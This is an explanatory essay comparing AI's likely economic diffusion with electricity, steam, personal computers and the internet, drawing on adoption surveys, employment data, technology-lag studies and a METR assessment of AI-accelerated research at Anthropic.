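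The factory record supports the limit on adaptation well. It also supports the limit on product development, since toolmakers took a long time to design machines around motors. It gives much less support to a limit on invention. Frank Sprague was selling a reliable motor of useful size in 1885. Nikola Tesla invented the alternating-current induction motor in 1888, and Westinghouse was selling it four years later.

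The stages also overlapped. In 1905, engineers were still arguing about whether each machine should have its own motor, but Detroit's electricity company was already lending motors to manufacturers and designing their installations free of charge. A forecaster who estimated a delay for each stage and added them up would overestimate the total. Critics of the essay add that AI, unlike electric motors, could itself speed up the later stages.

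### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Electricity offers more than one precedent. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is most like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. A forecaster who knew the answer would know what shape of growth to expect.

A light bulb improves work wherever people install it. Productivity growth rises while bulbs spread and returns to its old rate once everyone has them. If the bulb eventually raises output per hour by 10 percent and takes twenty years to spread, growth is about half a percentage point a year higher for those twenty years. A dynamo keeps improving and prompts further inventions, such as the single-storey factory laid out in a line. Each improvement or invention boosts growth as the bulb did, and because the boosts overlap, faster growth lasts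 longer. The microscope makes research more productive. Baily and colleagues call it an "invention of a method of invention" and expect such inventions to raise growth for a sustained period by making new ideas easier to find.

"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a research tool, like the microscope. Its best evidence is that the technology has steadily improved. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024, and the price of computing power on comparable graphics chips fell by 24 percent a year between 2007 and 2024. As examples of further inventions, the paper cites programming assistants, software that connects models to robots, and hospital tools that turn conversations into clinical notes. Some of its examples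 predate generative AI. JPMorgan Chase reported in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, that its contract-reading software had saved 360,000 hours of work. Widespread use was the hardest criterion to meet, because few firms other than the largest had adopted generative AI when the paper was written.

The evidence for the microscope was thinner. In the sample of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that Baily and colleagues used, 6.4 percent were typical of scientists' jobs, although scientists hold only 0.9 percent of American jobs. But tasks directly concerned with discovery accounted for only 0.9 percent of requests. Baily and colleagues also found that about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI alongside research in calls with investors. These figures show interest in using AI for research, but not that research became more productive. Early drafts cited a paper that seemed to show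 such a gain in materials science, but its author's institution later questioned whether the work was genuine. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and the case for the microscope has probably strengthened most since then, as AI systems have taken over more of the work of research.

The classes are not fully separate. Baily and colleagues list printing and the internet under both the dynamo and the microscope, and they note that demand for light bulbs led to central power stations. In 1999, David and Wright worried that lists of general-purpose technologies were growing too long, and that there might not have been enough time in history for so many revolutions. A longer list gives forecasters a larger reference class, but some of the added technologies are weaker examples.

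Choosing a class also gives little indication of when faster growth will start, only of how long it might last. Baily and colleagues warn that it may start slowly, because a dynamo's effects depend on complementary investment. They expect AI to eventually make a noteworthy contribution to productivity, but they consider a wide range of sizes and dates plausible.

### Which delays AI shares

AI avoids much of what held electricity back. An office needs no new wiring, motors or building to use it. Firms reach it over networks they already pay for, although its suppliers must build data centres and find electricity for them. A forecaster might therefore measure electricity's lag from around 1917, when cheap power from utilities was becoming widely available to American factories. Counted from then, the surge came only a few years later, and the switch was nearly complete after 12 years, in 1929.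 Counting from the creation of Britain's electricity board to the late 1930s gives a similar figure.

Those figures are probably too low for AI. American manufacturers had spent the twenty years before 1917 trying out group and unit drive, so they already knew how to use cheap power when it arrived. British manufacturers could copy them. Users of AI got access to it almost at once, with few finished examples to follow.

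Organisations that adopt AI still need the equivalent of a new factory layout. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout. Larger gains may require the hospital to change who checks scans, in what order, and with what training. Baily and colleagues cite research in which radiologists struggled to decide how much to trust an AI diagnosis, so combining the two gave disappointing results. They also report a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide profits. The mill owners Devine describes faced a similar problem, though the survey was taken too early to show how long it will last for AI.

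Liability may slow the adoption of AI, although it did not slow the adoption of electric motors in factories. The belts that carried power from a steam engine ran through holes in floors and walls, and fire spread through those holes. Group drive, in which one electric motor ran several machines, let owners do without the holes, and many owners then paid lower insurance premiums. Until courts or legislators decide whether the hospital, the doctor or the software company pays when AI misses a diagnosis, a cautious hospital has a reason to keep its old procedure.

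New organisations may avoid some of this, as new factories did. Amazon was using machine learning to forecast demand in 2009, but according to Baily and colleagues the technique became more common outside the internet giants only around 2018. Firms that were digital from their founding had less to rebuild. If newcomers designed around AI can take business from older firms, an industry can adapt even if most existing firms change little. That is easier to imagine in software or marketing than in hospitals, schools or courts, where new institutions are rare and existing ones can't simply close.

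### Steam, and whether lags are shrinking

Forecasters sometimes argue that each major technology has paid off faster than the one before. If so, they should shorten electricity's lag before applying it to AI. Steam is the obvious earlier case, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured its effect on British growth with methods that other economists had developed for computers. These methods add the contribution of investment in the new equipment to the productivity gains from the technology itself.

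James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts found that steam added only one or two hundredths of a percentage point a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, after high-pressure engines had made steam much cheaper to use. The peak therefore came 80 to 100 years after the patent, at least twice electricity's lag of 40 years.

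The length of the lag for computers, as for the internet, depends on the starting date. Baily and colleagues count about 50 years from the late 1940s, when engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design, to the productivity surge that economists attribute to information technology. That is longer than electricity's lag, but counting from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 gives about 25 years.

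A precedent can mislead forecasters even when its early growth closely matches that of the new technology. David and Wright noticed that computers' share of the services American firms got from their equipment had grown at almost exactly the same rate as secondary motors had spread between 1899 and 1914. They still advised against using the motors' later spread to predict that of computers. They argued that such matches are usually coincidences and that computers' future spread depended on business and policy decisions not yet made.

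Steam and electricity were also delayed for different reasons. Devine points out that a mill changing from water to steam kept its shafts, belts and machine layout, so owners had little to reorganise. Steam took a long time to spread largely because its engines burned too much coal, whereas electricity was delayed more by the need to reorganise factories. A shorter lag for electricity is therefore poor evidence that societies had become quicker at reorganising themselves. Rapidly improving AI models would shorten a delay caused by the technology's shortcomings, but they give much less reason to expect a quick end to one caused by the need to reorganise.

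## The internet and the personal computer as precedents

Surveys of individual users exist for personal computers (PCs) and the internet, but not for printing and electricity. The US government began asking people about computers in 1984 and later added questions about the internet. Economists have since asked Americans almost the same questions about AI, so forecasters can compare how fast people took up each technology. There is less evidence on how societies adapted, though economists have tracked changes in jobs, and the dates of the internet's main laws are on record.

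### Asking the 1984 question again

In October 1984 the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, first asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later, Bick, Blandin and Deming adapted that question for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), asking, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They added a similar question about use outside work.

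They asked more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 these questions in August and November 2024. The respondents came from an online panel, and the economists weighted the answers to match the working-age population. Everyone first read a definition of generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT. A quarter had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions.

About 40 percent of respondents used generative AI. Among workers, 27 percent used it for their job, and 9 percent had used it every workday in the previous week. People who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology, but the results are close to those of a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had tried ChatGPT by February 2024, and Bick and colleagues found 29 percent later that year.

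To compare technologies, the economists counted from the first mass-market version of each. They dated the PC from IBM's machine of August 1981, the internet from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired its network and commercial traffic could flow freely, and AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI reached about 40 percent of people in two years. The internet took about five years to get that far and the PC about twelve, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a shorter account by the same economists.

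Adoption rates at work were much closer. After two years, 27 percent of workers used AI, compared with 25 percent who used computers after three years. AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where 34 percent of people used AI but only 5 percent had used a computer at the same stage.

The PC and AI also attracted similar people at first. Graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use each technology, and the occupations that took up computers early have mostly taken up AI early too, with a correlation of 0.66. The main exception is that women used computers more than men did, because so many secretaries had one, while men use AI more. The early gaps in PC use between occupations lasted for decades. If AI follows the same path, the occupations behind now will still be behind in the 2040s.

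The 1984 survey had no questions about how much people used their computers, so Bick and colleagues added questions about time to their survey on AI. Someone who works 40 hours over five days might report using AI on several of them, but not all, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. That person used AI for between 1.3 percent of the work week (two days of 15 minutes) and 10 percent (four days of an hour). Adding up such ranges for all workers, including those who never used AI, they estimated that AI assisted between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of American work hours in November 2024.

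They also asked users how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. The answers averaged about two hours in a 40-hour week, which comes to 1.4 percent of work time when averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. People are probably not very good at estimating this. Even if the estimates are right, employers gain only if they find out about the saved time and expect more work, because otherwise staff can keep the time for themselves.

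Use has kept growing. In a later version of the paper, Bick and colleagues revised the late-2024 figure from 40 to 45 percent, and in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* they reported 54.6 percent, up ten points in a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which tracks several surveys, gives 62 percent for May 2026. The internet took about seven years to reach 60 percent, twice as long as AI.

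AI gained most of that lead in its first two years, when anyone with a browser could try it. Since then it has gained roughly ten percentage points a year, somewhat faster than the internet, which gained about eight points a year between its second and seventh years.

Nearly 90 percent of people who use AI told surveyors they used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day. In surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues, the share of workers using AI at work was still rising towards half, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues showed a decline.

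In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) took the ten most important tasks for each respondent's occupation from a government database and asked which ones the person did and which ones AI helped with. More than 20 percent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but use passed 70 percent in only one occupation in six, and in no individual task. They call this "widespread but shallow". People who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI for it.

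They also found that people with more experience of AI used it for more tasks. One explanation is that learning to use AI takes some effort, but each further use is easy. If so, existing users will use AI for more tasks even if few new people take it up.

### Start dates, units and the price of entry

These rankings depend on several choices, and the start date is the easiest to test. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 40 percent of Americans, counted from two start dates.

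| Technology | Later start | Years to 40% | Earlier start | Years to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | GPT-3 offered to developers, 2020 | 4 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 5 | Public web, 1991 | 9 |
| PC | IBM PC, 1981 | 12 | Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | 16 |

AI comes first in both columns, but comparing across columns can shrink or reverse its lead. If AI's count starts with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and the internet's starts with its commercial opening, AI's lead shrinks from three years to one. At work, AI then falls behind the PC, because it took four years to reach 27 percent of workers and the PC took three years to reach 25 percent.

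The 2022 start is defensible because GPT-3 was a programmers' tool with a waiting list, whereas the Apple II was a finished product that people could buy in shops. Bick and colleagues acknowledged the 1977 machines but preferred the IBM PC because it was the first to sell more than a million. They disclosed that they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

Another problem with the work comparison is that it makes computers seem to have spread faster than they did. The 1984 question covered any computer with a keyboard, including terminals connected to office mainframes. Many offices had those before 1981, so some of the 25 percent were using equipment that predated the IBM PC. AI has probably spread through workplaces faster than computers did, rather than at the same speed.

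Counting hours instead of people could reverse that result. AI assisted at most 5.4 percent of work hours in late 2024. Nobody recorded hours of computer use in 1984, but it is easy to calculate how much use would have matched AI:

5.4% of all work hours ÷ 25% of workers = 21.6% of each user's hours

That is about an hour and three quarters of an eight-hour day. It seems quite likely that the average computer user in 1984 spent longer than that at the keyboard, since many early users were secretaries and other office staff who typed for much of the day. If so, computers were ahead of AI in hours of use, even on the highest estimate for AI.

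Surveys of firms show lower adoption than surveys of workers. A Census Bureau survey found that 5.4 percent of American firms were using generative AI in February 2024. Six months later, more than a quarter of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used it. Part of the gap arises because most firms are small and the Census survey counts each firm once, however few people it employs. But workers had also started using AI without waiting for their employers to adopt it.

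Even among firms, the figure depends on what counts as adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) covers businesses in and around Missouri in May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reported no adoption, 25 percent were just testing AI, and at another 34 percent only a small share of employees used it regularly. The adoption rate is therefore nearly nine in ten if testing counts, but no more than three in ten if adoption requires regular use by more than a small share of employees.

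Price also affects how quickly people adopt a technology. IBM's PC cost $1,565 in 1981 without a monitor or disk drive, and going online in 1995 required a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free, and almost everyone already had a device they could use it on. By 2022, 97 percent of working-age Americans lived in a home with internet access. People therefore took up AI quickly partly because they had already spent decades buying computers and getting connected.

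A low price makes widespread use weaker evidence of value. A family that spent $1,565 on a computer presumably expected a lot from it, whereas someone may open a free chatbot out of mild curiosity. Bick and colleagues similarly point out that equal rates of use at work need not mean equal benefits. They add that low costs may help AI spread further.

### Is AI spreading fast or only reaching people fast?

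Narayanan and Kapoor, who drew on electrification for their four stages, reject the claim that people are adopting AI unusually quickly. In a 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that this claim confuses deployment with diffusion.

Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

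They especially criticize a popular chart on which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Netflix. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are social networks, which are not much use until other people join. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work, so the chart mostly measures how many people tried a product out of curiosity. Threads, a social network from Meta, initially grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but turned out to be "something of a dud".

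The criticism of the chart is convincing, but some of the other evidence now looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor note that ChatGPT took about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users, and treat this as a sharp slowdown. Yet OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024. Use of thinking models also jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which was an easier change than replacing a factory's line shafts.

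Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with dial-up internet is more useful because it explains why AI feels so fast. In the 1990s, many people first heard about the internet when they couldn't afford a PC. They tried it at work or at a friend's house while prices fell, so they had some practice by the time they got their own connection. The early internet was slow and had few websites, which gave them longer to learn. With AI, everybody gets each new capability at once and has to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still need time to learn and organisations need even longer to change.

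Bick and colleagues' surveys support a different reading. They count people who use AI rather than everyone with access to it, and by that measure AI has spread faster than the PC or the internet. The surveys also meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, since they record who uses AI, for how long and for what. Bick and colleagues estimated that the time workers were already saving in late 2024 could raise productivity by 1.1 percent if employers made use of it. On this view, shallow use is to be expected while people are still learning.

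Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the number of AI users, which has grown faster than it did for the personal computer or the internet. Their argument about how intensively people use AI is stronger, but nobody can say whether AI is ahead or behind on that measure, because no one asked how long people spent at their computers in 1984. A forecaster who cites the surveys as evidence of quick adaptation still has to show that work is changing.

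### Has the mix of jobs changed?

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has looked for such changes with a dissimilarity index, which measures how far the mix of occupations has moved from a starting date. The index adds up the changes in each occupation's share of workers, ignoring whether they are rises or falls, and halves the total:

index = ½ × sum of |share now − share at the start|

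Suppose an economy has 40 clerks, 30 programmers and 30 nurses, and later has 36 clerks, 31 programmers and 33 nurses. The occupations' shares change by 4, 1 and 3 percentage points. The index is half the sum of these changes, or 4 percent, which is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* compares changes in the mix of jobs since November 2022 with those that accompanied the PC in the 1980s and the internet in the late 1990s. After 33 months, the mix had changed marginally faster than in the earlier periods. Urwin (2025), in *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*, puts the gap with the internet period at about one percentage point. But Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that most of the shifts were already under way in 2021, so AI may not have caused even that small difference.

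The lab also found no rise in the share of unemployed people who came from jobs where AI could do much of the work. Its findings had barely changed by 14 October 2026, when it again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results rule out a sudden economy-wide collapse in office work, but they are much weaker evidence about AI's long-term effects. The index moved at a similar pace in the early years of the computer and the internet, which both eventually changed office work a great deal. One would therefore expect a reading like AI's after 33 months whether AI turns out to matter as much as the computer or hardly at all.

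The lab's comparison with AI use also has a weakness, because in 2025 the researchers measured use partly from records of conversations with Claude. Bick and colleagues criticise this approach in a 2026 paper because the software that sorts conversations into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation. Such software classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a task that the government database lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. Errors like this make a real link between AI use and employment harder to detect.

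The index also does not measure changes within jobs. An accountant who stops doing bookkeeping and spends the day checking an AI system's entries is still counted as an accountant. The commentator Dave Friedman argues that work has changed and that official job categories are too crude to show it. The PC's history makes this plausible, since many secretaries switched from typewriters to word processors in the 1980s without changing their job titles.

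### New hires

A sharp fall in hiring could also barely change the index, because new hires are a small part of the workforce. Suppose the occupations most exposed to AI employ 30 percent of workers, and 8 percent of those workers are in their early twenties. If employment in this group fell by 16 percent and everyone affected found work in other occupations, the index would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points (0.3 × 0.08 × 0.16).

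*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, America's largest payroll software company, and found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, after accounting for how each firm was doing. Employment among experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than assist with it. In a later update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026.

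*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, supports the same conclusion. Among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with previous summers. Nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change these results.

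These findings conflict less than they appear to. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop may be much worse off, but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all recent graduates, so losses in a few exposed subjects may not show up in it. In *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), Irwin and Brown suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. One accounting firm told the St. Louis Fed that AI had raised its capacity by 30 to 40 percent and reduced its need for a planned expansion, an effect that requires no layoffs.

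In Rogelberg (2026), *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, says other explanations for the weak job market are more realistic than AI. Firms hired heavily after the pandemic, interest rates then rose, and young people tend to suffer first when hiring slows. She expects the next recession to be the real test, because it would give firms a stronger reason to adopt AI. Similarly, expensive labour pushed American factories to reorganise around electric motors in the 1920s.

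### How long the internet's rules took

Legislators wrote the internet's first laws quickly but took decades to revise them. Liability for users' posts is the clearest example. In May 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service that moderated its message boards, could be liable for a user's post. In February 1996, only ten months after the internet's commercial opening, Congress overturned that approach with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Google, Facebook and YouTube did not yet exist, but courts were still applying Section 230 to all three in 2025.

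Privacy law followed a similar path in Europe. The European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995, based on a 1990 proposal that predated the public web. Its replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018, 23 years after the internet's commercial opening. The United States moved more slowly. Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998 but left general privacy rules to the states. California's general privacy law took effect in 2020, and Congress had still not passed one by 2025.

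Rules for large platforms took longest. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create, applied in full from February 2024. That is nearly 29 years after 1995, but only about 17 after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. The shorter figure is fairer, since legislators could hardly regulate social media before it existed. Norms have been just as slow to settle. Parents and schools were still arguing about the right age for social media when Australia barred under-16s from having accounts in December 2025.

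AI's first major law, the EU's AI Act, also arrived early, entering into force in August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release. Like the Data Protection Directive, it was proposed before the technology took its familiar form. The European Commission published its draft in 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after chatbots became popular. The internet's record suggests that forecasters should not treat an early law as a sign that society has adapted. Section 230 and the 1995 directive both came within a year of the internet's commercial opening, but the arguments over liability and privacy went on for decades.

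## Whether faster technical progress shortens the historical lags

People who say that AI is moving faster than electricity did may mean that its abilities are improving faster, that people are adopting it faster, or that institutions are changing faster because of it. They often support one of these claims with evidence for another. American surveys show that people adopted AI faster than the PC or the internet. But a forecaster who predicts a lag shorter than electricity's forty years needs evidence that institutions are changing faster, and that claim has the least evidence of the three.

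The claim about abilities is hard to test against earlier technologies, because no unit measures both an electric motor and a language model. Comparing AI with its own recent past is easier. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, used four measures. On three, models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration.

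### How long technologies take to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies faster. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

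These averages are close to electricity's forty years only by coincidence, so they don't confirm that figure. Electricity's forty years ran from a power station to reorganised factories within one country. The economists' **adoption lag** runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country, and their averages include many poor countries that got technologies late.

Records of use often begin after a technology has arrived, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date from the shape of its growth. In simplified form, their equation is:

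log of use = country's level + steady trend + b × ln(years since invention − adoption lag)

The bracket contains the number of years since arrival. Its logarithm rises by about a fifth a year after five years, but by only a twentieth a year after twenty. If growth is slowing more sharply in one country than in another, the technology probably reached the first country more recently. The level of a country's curve separately reflects how intensively people there use the technology. The method gave usable estimates for 65 percent of country-technology pairs. Most of the implausible estimates came from pairs whose records missed the early, curved part of growth.

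Over two centuries, poor countries began getting new technologies with less delay but fell further behind in how much they used them. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these changes would have multiplied the income gap between Western and other countries by 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. It actually grew by a factor of 3.9. Much of the widening came from late arrival of technologies in the nineteenth century and from low use in the twentieth.

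Recent technologies show the same split between how soon they arrive and how intensively they are used. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other. Yet estimates in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, imply that developing economies used the internet only about 44 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

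### Extending the trend to AI

Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies. The average lag falls from 119 years for steam and motor ships, which they date to 1788, to two years for 4G mobile networks, which date from 2009. For technologies invented before 1990, their fitted trend is:

ln(lag) = 4.255 − 0.00923 × (year of invention − 1820)

If ChatGPT's release in 2022 counts as AI's invention, one trend gives a lag of about 11 years. A separate trend for technologies invented after 1990 gives about 1.6 years.

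The shorter figure depends on only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Fink and colleagues measured their deployment rather than their use, by counting the people who lived within range of a signal. The data end in 2023, so they can't yet include a country that waits thirty years for 4G, which makes recent lags look shorter than they will turn out to be. The estimates are also rough. For a tenth of the countries in the 4G sample, the method dates 4G's arrival to at least a year before its launch.

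The older trend is based on more cases, but it fits some of them poorly. The table compares it with the average lags that Fink and colleagues estimated. The trend describes a typical lag on a logarithmic scale, so it should fall a little below the averages.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag | Lag on the pre-1990 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 40 years |
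| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 20 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 17 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 17 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 17 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 16 years |

Electric cars took more than twice as long to spread as phones and PCs with the same invention date. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, ease of expansion and government support explain why some green technologies spread slowly. They date the electric car's invention to a 1973 General Motors prototype, although Americans could buy electric cars in the 1890s.

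AI probably belongs with phones and PCs, since people reach it over existing networks. But extending the trend would only predict how soon AI reaches each country, and people in most countries could already use ChatGPT within months of its release. Forecasters need to know how long people take to reorganise work around a technology after it arrives, and nobody has a comparable series for that lag. The few cases in which economists have measured something similar, such as steam, electricity and computers, show no clear decline.

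### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous included about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer ones are harder to check for safety.

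The AI Futures Project answers that courts and hospitals are among the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It thinks AI fits easily into existing work because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

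The figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's survey, in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, though "clinical decisions" may cover much more than diagnosis. Even if the higher figure is right, it measures diffusion, and the doctors' hospitals may not have changed anything in response.

Bold adopters set the pace for everyone only if they can take business from the rest. Suppose that firms employing 5 percent of workers use AI to double output per worker, while other firms stay as they are. Average output per worker rises by 5 percent. If the bold firms then win enough customers to employ half the workforce, the total increase reaches 50 percent. That could happen among software companies, but not among courts, because a court that adopts AI does not take cases from a slower court in the next county.

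The AI Futures Project also argues that the average firm matters less than AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. It cites the American tariffs of 2025. Several popular AI models recommended a formula similar to the one used for the tariffs, which led to suspicions that officials had used AI to set them. The government denied this. If the suspicions were right, one short session with a chatbot affected world trade, so hours of use would be a poor guide to AI's importance. The group also cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies.

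Fast adoption of AI by governments and armies is a good argument about power, but a weaker one about how quickly societies will adapt. It gives everyone else more to adapt to without helping them adapt faster. If an official works out new tariffs in an afternoon, an importer may still need a year to find new suppliers.

The AI Futures Project makes a better case against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits. They had cited the two decades that self-driving cars took to develop as evidence that AI must learn slowly in the real world. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the delay may come from how inefficiently AI learns from data, and that could improve. But faster learning would not necessarily shorten the time needed to prove that the cars are safe. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so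 a company would need hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars kill fewer people.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project sets the precedents aside mainly because of what could happen inside AI laboratories. These laboratories face little regulation, their staff are expert users, and nothing stops them from using their newest models immediately. If AI speeds up AI research, the improved AI can speed it up further, a loop known as **recursive self-improvement**. The group expects this to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which could then help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

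There is now direct evidence that the loop has started. It comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

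The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the ratio to 1.4. The lower figure may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

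Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the current acceleration is not explained by faster growth in computing power for training. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old rate, rather than twice.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, so readers have to trust METR on part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear once Anthropic's internal models are included. Other organisations can't use those models, so they can't reorganise around them.

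For the rate of AI progress to double, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds of past progress.

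Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, assumes that the two matter about equally, which makes progress in methods proportional to the square root of the researchers' work. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

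If she is roughly right, a tenfold gain in researchers' work has only doubled the pace of progress, even at a company unusually well suited to AI. Most organisations depend on more things that AI can't speed up, such as patients' recovery times or a customer's budget cycle. Progress at Anthropic may well keep accelerating over the next year, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it. But METR measured how quickly one company's models improve on well-specified tasks, not how quickly anyone outside the company adapts to them.

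### When the rest of the process stays slow

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will set the pace even if AI keeps improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took six, making the search ten times as fast would cut the total only from 10 years to 6.4, and even instant discovery would leave six years of testing.

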